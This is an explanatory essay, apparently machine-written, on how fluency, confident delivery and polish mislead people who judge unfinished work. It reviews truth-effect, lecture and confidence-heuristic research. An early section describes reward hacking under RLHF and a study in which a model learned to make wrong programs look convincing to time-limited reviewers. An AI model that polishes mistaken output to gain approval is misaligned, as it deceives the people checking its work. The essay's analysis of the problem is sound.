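# How fluency, confidence and polish mislead people who judge unfinished work

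## What a judge of unfinished work can and cannot see

People often have to judge work before anyone knows how it will turn out. Funding panels score research that nobody has done yet, editors read drafts, and engineers approve programs after trying them on a handful of inputs. Because these judges cannot see the result, they rely partly on how easily the work reads, how sure its author sounds and how finished it looks. Psychologists have studied the influence of such features for decades. More recently the same problem has come up for people who check the output of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

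In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten students of computer science and electronic engineering judged whether programs written by a language model were correct, with ten minutes for each program. They could read the problem and the code, write test cases and run the program on them. They could not see the tests the researchers used for scoring, which people without a time limit had written (34 per problem on average). A program counted as correct only if it passed all of these tests. After ten minutes, a reviewer knows how the code reads and what it returned on the inputs they tried, but inputs the reviewer didn't think of may well decide whether the program is right.

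*Partial work* is work that someone judges before its outcome is known or before anyone can fully check it. A complete program counts as partial work if its reviewer has no time to test it properly. A *cue* is a visible feature that a judge uses to infer a quality they cannot see directly. A passed test is a cue to correctness, and so is tidy code, though probably a weaker one.

Three kinds of cue matter most here, and people easily confuse them. *Processing fluency* is how easy it feels to take in a piece of information. Unkelbach and Greifeneder, in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, treat it as an experience that accompanies any kind of mental work, from reading a sentence to retrieving a memory. Fluency therefore depends on the reader as much as on the text, and a proof that feels easy to a specialist may feel hard to a student. *Expressed confidence*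 is how sure a speaker or text sounds, as distinct from how often it is right. *Polish* is surface finish, such as good prose, tidy layout or a realistic mock-up of a product.

Fluency, confidence and polish can occur separately. A colleague's email can be easy to read but tentative ("I think the bug is in the login code, but I haven't checked"), a well-typeset paper can be hard to follow, and a misspelled forum post can sound certain. But the three tend to occur together, since an editor who polishes a paragraph usually makes it easier to read and may also cut the hedges. An experiment that changes one of them can therefore easily change another by accident.

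### The lens model

Psychologists commonly describe this situation with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in his research on perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the analogy to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who held that people perceive objects only through the information that reaches them, much as one sees through a lens. The model places cues between a hidden quality, which researchers call the criterion, and the judge's verdict. For the program reviewer, the criterion is correctness, the verdict is a yes or no, and the cues include the test results and the look of the code.

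*Cue validity* is how well a cue tracks the quality people take it to indicate (Brunswik's followers say "ecological validity"). *Cue use* is how strongly the judge's verdict depends on the cue, whatever its validity. Researchers usually estimate both as correlations over many cases, and they measure the judge's accuracy as the correlation between the verdicts and the actual quality.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Because Hammond had the IQ test results, he could work out how each inkblot score related to the patients' actual IQ as well as to the clinicians' estimates.

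Without the IQ tests, he would have had evidence only of which cues the judges used. Many studies of ratings have the same limitation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed people's ratings of 29,347 chatbot responses and found that features such as length and formatting were associated with the ratings. This is evidence that people used those features as cues, but ratings alone cannot show whether the longer responses were also better.

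Ledyard Tucker published an equation in 1964 that splits a judge's accuracy into parts. If we leave out a term for patterns that simple weighted sums of the cues fail to capture, it reads:

accuracy = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>

Here R<sub>e</sub> is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion, R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the judge applies his or her own weights, and G is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one. If R<sub>e</sub> is 0.5, a judge who weights the cues ideally and with perfect consistency reaches an accuracy of only 0.5, and any inconsistency or misplaced weight lowers it further. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the lens model to language models that act as judges, and draws the same distinction between judging poorly for lack of valid cues and judging poorly by ignoring or misusing valid cues. A code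 reviewer who lacks valid cues needs more tests, while one who has informative test results but goes by the neatness of the code needs to give the test results more weight.

A cue misleads when people rely on it more than its validity warrants. Unkelbach and Greifeneder similarly argue that a cue's validity should ideally determine its weight in a judgment, and that a mismatch between the two can fairly be called a bias. One of their examples is investors who rate a stock more highly because its name is easy to pronounce. But relying on a cue is not in itself a mistake. People more often believe statements that are easy to process, and according to Unkelbach and Greifeneder such statements usually are true, partly because a claim heard from several sources is both easier to process and more likely to be right. A judge who ignored fluency altogether would sometimes throw away useful information.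 Fluency and polish become misleading when something makes the work easier to read or more polished without making it better.

### How training can wear out a cue

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models, could do this on a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, along with others such as practice on problems whose answers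 a computer can check. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style.

The weak point is that training relies on stand-ins for what developers want. They may want a correct answer, but they collect the opinion of a person who may have had only a few minutes to look at it, and training raises the reward model's prediction of that opinion. If raters rely on polish to judge answers, the reward model will tend to score polish highly, and the language model can gain reward by polishing everything, including its mistakes. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy, which is why developers commonly limit how far training can move a model from its starting point.

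An example with invented numbers shows how this would affect a judge. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. Before training, 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones are polished. After training, 90% of both kinds are polished, and the model is right as often as before.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: polished | 48 | 12 | 60 | 80% |
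| Before: unpolished | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| After: polished | 54 | 36 | 90 | 60% |
| After: unpolished | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right once we know that it is polished. We take the probability that an answer is both right and polished and divide it by the probability that it is polished at all. Before training:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%

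After training:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.54 / 0.90 = 60%

The 60% is the base rate, the share of all answers that are right, so noticing polish after training doesn't help a reader judge whether an answer is correct. Before training, polish was informative because right answers were nearly three times as likely to be polished as wrong ones (80% versus 30%). Once the two are equally likely to be polished, polish is no longer a valid cue, however common it has become.

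Before training, a judge who accepted every polished answer and rejected every other would have accepted 48 right answers and rejected 28 wrong ones, giving the correct verdict 76 times out of 100. After training, the same rule gives the correct verdict only 58 times, slightly worse than accepting everything. The judge's *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs accepted as right, has risen from 30% to 90%. The number of answers the judge approves has also risen, from 60 to 90, so anyone who tracked approval alone would conclude that the model had improved a great deal.

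Unlike the judge in this example, who never changes the rule, a real judge could learn to discount polish after repeatedly seeing polished answers turn out to be wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more correct.

### Why missing outcomes and short time should matter

Learning to discount a cue takes feedback. Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe an experiment in which people judged whether they had seen a name earlier in the session. Some names appeared in high contrast, which made them easy to read, and others in low contrast. During a practice phase, participants learned after each answer whether they were right. For some participants, the easy-to-read names were mostly ones they had seen earlier, and for others they were mostly new. In the test that followed, contrast was unrelated to whether a name was old or new, but participants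 kept treating easy-to-read names as old or new according to what practice had taught them. They may have learned a rule about contrast rather than about the feeling of ease, but Unkelbach found the same kind of reversal in later work where the ease came from earlier exposure.

Judges of partial work often never learn whether they were right. A panel that turns down a research proposal, for example, will usually not find out what the research would have shown. Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Experienced fire commanders can have both. When either is missing, people still have intuitions, which can feel just as compelling. These intuitions often come from answering an easier question in place of the hard one. When people are told that a student named Julie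 read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her college grades, they tend to name grades about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. A reviewer might similarly replace "is this program correct?" with "does this look like the work of someone who knows how to program?"

Time pressure should push in the same direction, because checking the content takes effort and noticing how it reads takes almost none. Greifeneder and Bless (2007), in *Relying on accessible content versus accessibility experiences*, asked 87 students to think of either two or five arguments for a new medical fee. Five arguments make a stronger case but are harder to come up with. Some students then gave their opinion of the fee under pressure, with seven seconds per question and an eight-digit number to remember. They liked the fee better after thinking of two arguments than after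 five (3.8 against 2.8 on a nine-point scale), as if they were going by how easily the arguments had come. Students without the pressure leaned the other way (3.5 after two arguments, 4.3 after five). The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant, but neither comparison was convincing on its own.

Some evidence also counts against a simple rule that people judge a claim by how easily reasons come to mind. In *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026) had people write two or six reasons for or against a news headline and then rate its credibility. The number of reasons had no reliable effect on the ratings, including in an experiment that gave some participants a 20-second limit. In the experiment without a limit, though, even people who wrote only two reasons found the task hard, so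 the difference in ease may have been too small to affect their ratings.

Both studies concern how easily people think up reasons, which is quite different from reviewing a proposal or a program. It is therefore a hypothesis that people judging unfinished work rely more on fluency, expressed confidence and polish when they have less time and when they seldom learn how earlier cases turned out. It would be evidence against this hypothesis if neat code swayed reviewers who had a whole day for each program and could see a record of their past mistakes just as much as it swayed reviewers who had ten minutes.

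## Statements that are easy to read are more often judged true

Psychologists have mostly studied fluency with material much simpler than a proposal or a program. They use single statements of fact that participants cannot look up, such as the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false statement "The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947." Participants who don't know whether a statement is true have to guess. An experimenter can make the statement easier to process without changing what it claims, so any resulting increase in belief cannot be due to its content.

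### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had participants rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions held two weeks apart. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, were plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. Some of the statements were repeated in each session. Over the sessions, participants became more certain that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the other statements did not change. Psychologists call this the *truth effect*, or the illusory truth effect.

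Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies published up to 2006 and estimated the illusory truth effect at 0.39 to 0.50 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). That would be about half a point on a seven-point scale if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The effect is smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia statements (0.41).

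Ye and colleagues found that repetition had about the same effect on judgments of truth in tests that showed each statement for five seconds or less (0.42) as in tests where participants set their own pace (0.37). This counts somewhat against the idea that people rely more on fluency when they are short of time, since the effect should then be larger in the fast tests. But this evidence is weak, because only 29 of the 366 estimates came from the fast tests, and extra time is of little use to someone who cannot check the statement.

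What people do when they first encounter a statement seems to matter more. The effect was 0.47 when they only read or heard the statements, and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. When they judged truth right away, the effect fell to 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth early prompts people to use what they already know, but they also cite studies in which the benefit wore off after about two days. A reviewer who starts checking on the first read may therefore be less affected than one who skims a draft and evaluates it later, although none of these experiments involved reviewing drafts.

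Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) tested whether repetition would raise belief even in statements that participants had been told were false (described in Reber and Unkelbach, 2010, *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*). Participants heard half the statements in a man's voice and half in a woman's, and the experimenters told them that one voice spoke only truths and the other only falsehoods. In a later session, participants judged statements from the false voice true more often than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten which voice went with which statement, but the statements still felt easy to process. In *Reading is believing*, students who had little memory of the source also found statements more valid after reading them several times, even when the source was unreliable.

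Labeling a claim false can still be useful. Ye and colleagues found that when studies gave some sign during the first exposure that a statement was false, repetition lowered belief slightly, by 0.18 standard deviations on average. When the sign was an unreliable source, as in the experiment with the two voices, the average drop was 0.73 standard deviations, though this comes from an exploratory analysis of only 16 estimates. Begg and colleagues' result is therefore not typical of later work.

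Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) found a particularly large reversal in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*. They showed students 60 statements and, 15 minutes later, had them judge these along with 60 new ones. The table gives the share of emotionally neutral statements that students judged true. Each range covers both factually true and factually false statements.

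| What students learned before judging | Old statements judged true | New statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the old statements | 72–75% | 38–39% |
| All old statements were false | 15–19% | 55–61% |

These students could tell that a statement was false just by recognizing it from earlier. The participants who heard two voices had the harder task of remembering which voice had said it. Belief in a discredited claim probably grows mainly when the claim still feels familiar but people have forgotten why they should doubt it.

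### Color contrast and rhyme

Repeating a claim makes it easier to read, but it can also lead people to believe it for a reason unrelated to ease. Someone who remembers hearing the claim before may infer that several sources support it. To test the effect of ease alone, researchers have to vary how easy a claim is to read without repeating it.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) used color to make statements easier or harder to read. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true significantly more often than chance. The difference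 was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a third of the effect of repeating a statement.

The effect may also be less reliable than psychologists once thought. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments with high-contrast and low-contrast statements and found that contrast had no effect on truth judgments. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the higher contrast had made them easier to read. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may not be robust.

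Adding or removing rhyme is another way to change a statement's form while keeping its meaning. In McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), *The Keats heuristic*, people read unfamiliar sayings in a rhyming form ("Woes unite foes") or a non-rhyming one ("Woes unite enemies"). They found both forms equally comprehensible but judged the rhyming form a more accurate description of human behavior. In the same researchers' follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), people judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks." Because replacing any word might make a saying sound worse, the researchers also replaced words in sayings that had never rhymed, such as "rich" with "wealthy" in "Fools live poor to die rich." This made no difference to how accurate people found them. The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers cautioned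 participants to judge a saying's claim and not its poetic qualities.

Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, repeated the experiment in Croatian with 153 people and 50 little-known proverbs. On a seven-point scale of accuracy, rhyming proverbs scored 5.28 in their original form and 5.04 when a synonym removed the rhyme. Proverbs that had never rhymed scored 4.96 both in their original form and with a synonym substituted. Among participants who were asked to attend only to meaning, removing the rhyme lowered the score by less, from 5.19 to 5.10. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the study gives no good evidence that the instruction helped, though 153 people may be too few to detect such a small effect.

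Rhyme may not persuade by making a sentence easier to process. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's participants found the rhyming and non-rhyming versions equally easy to comprehend, and the researchers attribute the effect partly to aesthetic qualities. A rhyme could make a sentence smoother to take in without making it clearer, or people could simply like it more. In either case, editors and reviewers can give a well-turned sentence some credibility that its content hasn't earned.

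### How ease comes to count as truth

The usual explanation is that people notice how easy a statement feels but are poor at telling why. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, points out that a text can be hard to follow because the arguments are incoherent, the light is bad or the reader is tired, and that the feeling of difficulty is much the same in each case. In one experiment he describes, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise to be more demanding, because they mistook the difficulty of reading the instructions for the difficulty of the exercise.

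To judge whether a claim is true, people ask whether it fits with other things they know, whether it is internally consistent and whether others accept it. Claims that pass these checks tend to be easier to process, because they are familiar or coherent. According to Schwarz, a person can therefore take the feeling of ease as a sign of truth instead of working through the checks, and will often get a sensible answer. But the feeling can mislead when it has another source, such as a clear font. People rely on it less if they realize that the font is responsible.

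Surprise may also play a part. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998) in which people read real words, made-up words that are easy to pronounce ("HENSION") and made-up words that are hard to pronounce ("STOFWUS"), and later said which ones they had seen before. Real words were the easiest to process, but people most often falsely remembered words like "HENSION." People expect to read real words easily, but when a meaningless word is also easy to read, they seem to explain the unexpected ease by supposing that they have seen the word before. Hansen and colleagues (2008) reported something similar for truth judgments, with larger effects when an easy statement followed a run of harder ones. Aktepe and Heck failed to reproduce this finding, so the role of surprise in truth judgments is uncertain.

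One rival explanation is that people believe easily processed statements because they find them pleasant. Unkelbach and colleagues tested this by including cheerful and gloomy versions of the same invented facts, such as a lower or a higher divorce rate in Grenada. Repetition raised belief in both about equally, so pleasantness probably doesn't explain the truth effect. Ye and colleagues discuss another account, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and people judge truth by how coherent those links are. This account is compatible with the one based on ease of processing, since a well-connected statement would also be easier to process.

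Unkelbach (2007) argued in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people learn from experience to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. He found that practice can reverse this association, as it can for the names discussed in the previous section. Participants trained on obviously true or false statements, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold," with either the true or the false ones shown in high contrast. They then judged obscure statements, such as one about whether cactuses can reproduce without fertilization. Participants whose training had made the true statements easy to read judged easy-to-read statements true more often, while those trained with easy-to-read falsehoods judged them true less often. In a further experiment, participants who had learned from contrast that easy statements were false also became less inclined to believe repeated statements.

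A short training session can thus reverse the link between ease and truth, so the link is probably not fixed, although this doesn't prove that people ordinarily acquire it by the same kind of learning. The transfer from contrast to repetition is also in doubt. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that a reversal learned with contrast did not carry over to repetition, and that the link was harder to reverse when the training itself used repetition. The usual explanation assumes that ease feels the same whatever its source, but if so, a lesson about one source should apply to the other. A reviewer who has learned to distrust attractive layout may therefore still be swayed by familiar phrasing.

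Even without training, the setting can change how people interpret ease. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, reasoned that people expect false stories to circulate widely on social media, and so might take familiarity there as a bad sign. They showed 49 people 20 statements for two and a half seconds each, then asked whether each of these and 20 new statements had been used as fake news on social media. People said yes for 52% of the old statements and 42% of the new ones, and a larger second experiment gave the same pattern. But when the researchers asked only whether statements were false in a third experiment, without mentioning social media, repetition made people say "false" less often. Repetition therefore doesn't just make people more likely to say yes to whatever the experimenter asks.

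The fake-news question leaves some room for another interpretation. Participants had to judge whether a statement had been in circulation as well as whether it was fake, and feeling that they had seen it before is reasonable evidence that it had been in circulation.

### Is ease a good reason to believe something?

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are often justified in taking ease as a sign of truth. They borrow their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough. For judgments of true or false, they take "often enough" to mean reliably above 50% correct.

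Their analysis covers only statements that a person has met before, so the ease comes from repetition. Bayes' rule gives the probability that such a statement is true, given that it feels fluent:

P(true | fluent) = [P(fluent | true) × P(true)] / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

P(true) is the share of true statements among all those the person has met. Reber and Unkelbach then assume that meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are then the same number and cancel out. Since P(true) and P(false) add up to 1, what remains is:

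P(true | fluent) = P(true)

A fluent statement is therefore more likely to be true than false as long as most of the statements a person meets are true.

How often people end up being right also depends on how often they go along with the feeling. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) had 71 students judge 120 difficult statements, half of which the students had seen half an hour earlier, and the students called 58.7% of those earlier statements true. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60%. They then suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of fluent statements are true. Out of 100 fluent statements:

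| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged true | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Judged false | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

People get the 54 and the 4 right, which makes 58 out of 100:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The same people would be right 50% of the time if only half of the fluent statements were true, and 40% of the time if none were.

This defense is weaker than it may seem. People in the example accept 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, so ease doesn't help them tell the two apart. Someone who answered "true" at random 60% of the time, without reading the statements, would also score 58%, and someone who believed everything would score 90%. The accuracy above chance comes entirely from the base rate, as it did for the invented chatbot answers in the previous section once right and wrong ones were equally polished. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that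 their assumption of equal fluency may be wrong. False statements might be harder to process because they fit less well with what a person knows, which would make ease a better cue than their calculation implies.

A reviewer of their paper made a different calculation, which they print in a footnote. The reviewer counted all possible statements, including the enormous number of false ones that nobody ever utters. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 possible statements is true, that a third of the true ones are fluent, and that 1 in 1,000 of the false ones is. Then:

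P(true | fluent) = (1/3 × 1/1000) / (1/3 × 1/1000 + 1/1000 × 999/1000) ≈ 1/4

On these numbers, a fluent statement is probably false. Yet ease is far more informative here than in Reber and Unkelbach's own example, because it raises the chance that a statement is true from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4. Whether ease is informative is a separate question from whether to believe an easy statement, and the answer to the second depends heavily on which statements we count. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people only have to judge the statements they encounter. That seems fair for everyday life, but it means their conclusion depends on who or what selected those statements.

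Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that most statements people encounter are true. There are endless wrong figures for the present height of the Great Pyramid but only one right one (138.75 meters, in their example), so people should hear the right one more often unless a particular error becomes established. Speakers also usually try to say what they believe. One comparison found inaccuracies in less than 2% of the cancer information on both Wikipedia and a professionally reviewed website. However, Reber and Unkelbach say that no direct evidence exists on the share of true statements people encounter in a normal week. They also say the assumption fails in some settings, such as advertising and political campaigns, where someone may repeat a false claim because repetition makes people more likely to believe it.

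The defense is of little use to a person judging unfinished work. Reber and Unkelbach say that it does not apply to statements people meet for the first time, and a new proposal or program is usually new to its reviewer. How easy it is to read depends mostly on the writing and layout, so we would need separate evidence that well-written work tends to be better. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally harmful and assumes that the judge has no other evidence. But a reviewer can often run a test or check a reference, and approving a faulty program may do much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

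Five later experiments, with 712 participants in total, tested more directly whether true statements are easier to process. People rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false, and they found correct sums easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. But when they did not know whether a statement was true, the true ones were no easier to read. The feeling of ease followed what people already believed. If this holds for more complex material, a mathematician may well feel that a familiar false step doesn't read right, but the feeling is unlikely to reveal an error to someone who cannot already spot it.

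### Hard-to-read fonts

If ease makes people accept claims too readily, difficulty might make them more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) reported this effect in *Overcoming Intuition*. They gave 40 Princeton students three short problems that often prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Of the students who read the problems in a normal font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a small, faint font.

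The result did not replicate. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on how many problems people solved. They also found no benefit for people of different ability or in different settings. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly but did not improve their reasoning. An editor who sends referees badly formatted manuscripts will probably annoy them without making them more careful.

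These failed replications concern how well people reason, not what they believe, so they don't weaken the evidence that repeating a statement makes it seem truer. The rhyme effect also stands, though it rests on much less research. The effect of color contrast has had its own trouble replicating, so it is risky to assume that good typography alone makes a claim more believable. As a remedy, asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first read it has much better support than making the statement harder to read.

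## Confident lecturers and confident advisers

The statements in truth-effect experiments usually appear on a screen without being attributed to anyone. When a person presents the material, the audience can also hear how confident the speaker sounds. Researchers can study this with lectures by keeping the words the same, changing the delivery and testing what students learned. Experiments on advice are closer to a reviewer's situation, because a reviewer also has to decide how much weight to give someone else's opinion.

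### Smooth and halting lectures

In 2013 Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same instructor explained a scientific concept using the same script. In one video she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the results. Students rated the instructor 4.2 on a five-point scale in the smooth video and 1.5 in the halting one. The two groups did not differ significantly on a later memory test, but those who saw the smooth video had expected to remember about twice as much as they did, while those who saw the halting video predicted their scores fairly well.

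The students' predictions are better evidence of a mistake than their low ratings, because the researchers could compare the predictions with the test scores. The low ratings could have been fair, since someone who stumbles through her notes is lecturing badly, and it is reasonable to suspect that she hasn't prepared.

A one-minute video of ten simple ideas gives students little to judge by except the instructor. Carpenter and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with a 22-minute animated lecture prepared for an actual class. Its subject was signal detection theory, which deals with how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Students heard but did not see the instructor, who either spoke smoothly or hesitated, said "um" and trailed off. They then predicted their scores on a 20-question test, which they took after different delays.

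| Time before the test | Students | Predicted score, smooth | Predicted score, halting | Actual score, smooth | Actual score, halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 minute | 70 | 62% | 62% | 66% | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 102 | 44% | 48% | 56% | 62% |
| 1 day | 91 | 63% | 57% | 60% | 52% |

In all three experiments, students rated the smooth instructor as more knowledgeable, organized, prepared and effective, but the test scores they predicted for themselves did not differ significantly between the two versions. Even students who clearly preferred one instructor did not, on average, expect to do better on the test. The predictions also had some validity, correlating with actual scores at 0.30 to 0.44.

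In the last experiment, Carpenter and colleagues asked students what they had based their predictions on. More than half said they had relied heavily on the material or on their own ability to learn. Only 27% of those who heard the smooth version, and 45% of those who heard the halting one, said they had relied heavily on the instructor. Among those who relied heavily on the instructor, students who heard the smooth version overestimated their scores, while those who heard the halting one did not. This fits the 2013 result, but it comes from just 33 people, 12 of whom had heard the smooth version, and the difference between the groups was barely significant.

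Students in that experiment correctly felt they had learned more from the smooth lecture, scoring 60% after it and 52% after the halting one. The higher scores did not appear in the other two experiments, so they may be a fluke, or a halting lecture may be easier to forget overnight.

Most later studies found the same pattern. Toftness and colleagues (2018) used a 31-minute video in which students could see the instructor. Students who saw the smooth version thought they had learned more, but they did no better on a test, whether they took it immediately or a day later. Witherby and Carpenter (2022), in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, had students watch the 22-minute lecture on their own computers. Again, the smooth version made students think they had learned more without affecting their scores. In a second experiment they also lowered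 the picture quality, which didn't affect learning, students' sense of having learned or their ratings of the instructor. Students seem to have treated a poor picture as a technical problem rather than a sign of poor teaching. Witherby and Carpenter also cite one study with a different result.

A smooth delivery is easier to follow and also more confident, and we can't tell from these experiments which matters more. Cues that have nothing to do with confidence, such as an accent, can also affect ratings. Witherby and Carpenter describe an experiment by Sanchez and Khan (2016) in which students heard the same lecture from either a native English speaker or someone with a foreign accent. The students learned equally well from both but rated the native speaker as the more effective teacher.

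### A class that felt worse and taught more

In most of these experiments, delivery made little difference to learning. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching that did differ in how much students learned. The experiment involved 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For a class on static equilibrium, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to a fluent lecture in which the instructor solved example problems. The other half tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solutions. The groups switched for the next class, on fluids. Both kinds of class used the same handouts and solutions.

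At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than those in the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Anyone choosing between the two types of class by these ratings would have chosen the less effective one.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this largely to fluency. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and after the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class no longer predicted the feeling of learning. The researchers treat the rating as a measure of fluency because interviewees said they had understood it to be about clear explanations, organization and flow. But feeling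 that they had learned a lot could also have led students to rate the instructor as more effective. The active classes were also more tiring and frustrating, which could have lowered students' opinion of them regardless of fluency.

The feeling of learning matched test scores better among students who had started out knowing more physics. This resembles the finding in the previous section that true statements felt easier to read only when people already knew they were true. In both cases, feelings were a more reliable guide for people who already knew more and so had less need of them.

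### The "Dr. Fox" lecture

The best-known study of persuasive lecturing is weaker evidence than any of these. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor lecture on game theory in medical education under the name Dr. Myron L. Fox. According to Armstrong (1980), he spoke three times, to 55 people in total, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, and filled the hour with double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. His listeners found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense.

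Naftulin and colleagues concluded that an expressive speaker could make people believe they had learned something from a lecture without content. But they had no comparison lecture with real content, and people can approve of a lecture without believing they learned from it. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad showed the original video to new audiences and also asked them about their learning. They found that the students enjoyed the lecture, as before, but did not believe they had learned from it. The lecture is therefore good evidence that a performer can win high ratings with empty material, but not that audiences mistake enjoyment for learning.

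### The confidence heuristic

Listeners may have good reason to go by a speaker's confidence. Thomas and McFadyen proposed in 1995 that people follow a *confidence heuristic*, finding a message more persuasive the more confidently someone expresses it. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. One friend has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better, and the other knows nothing about either restaurant. If she sounds sure and he goes along with her, both get a better meal, even if she never explains why.

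For the rule to work, the two people must want the same outcome, and speakers must generally express confidence in proportion to what they know. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that under these conditions the rule leads both people to the best joint choice. It is most useful when the evidence is hard to share directly. A used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years doesn't want the same outcome as the customer. The dealer probably knows more about the car, but the customer has reason to doubt that the dealer's confidence reflects that knowledge.

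Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic with pairs of people who earned money by agreeing on the right answer. In the first experiment, partners tried to pick out a suspect from nine photographs. Each had a composite picture of the kind police make from witness descriptions, and could talk about it but not show it. One partner's picture closely resembled one of the faces, while the other's did not strongly resemble any. Each partner received 40 pence if both chose the right face, 20 pence if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

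The second experiment replaced the faces with an easier task, in which partners decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One partner's third shape was clearly closer to one of the two, and the other partner's was midway between them. The third experiment used the same task, but some pairs talked face to face and others exchanged instant messages.

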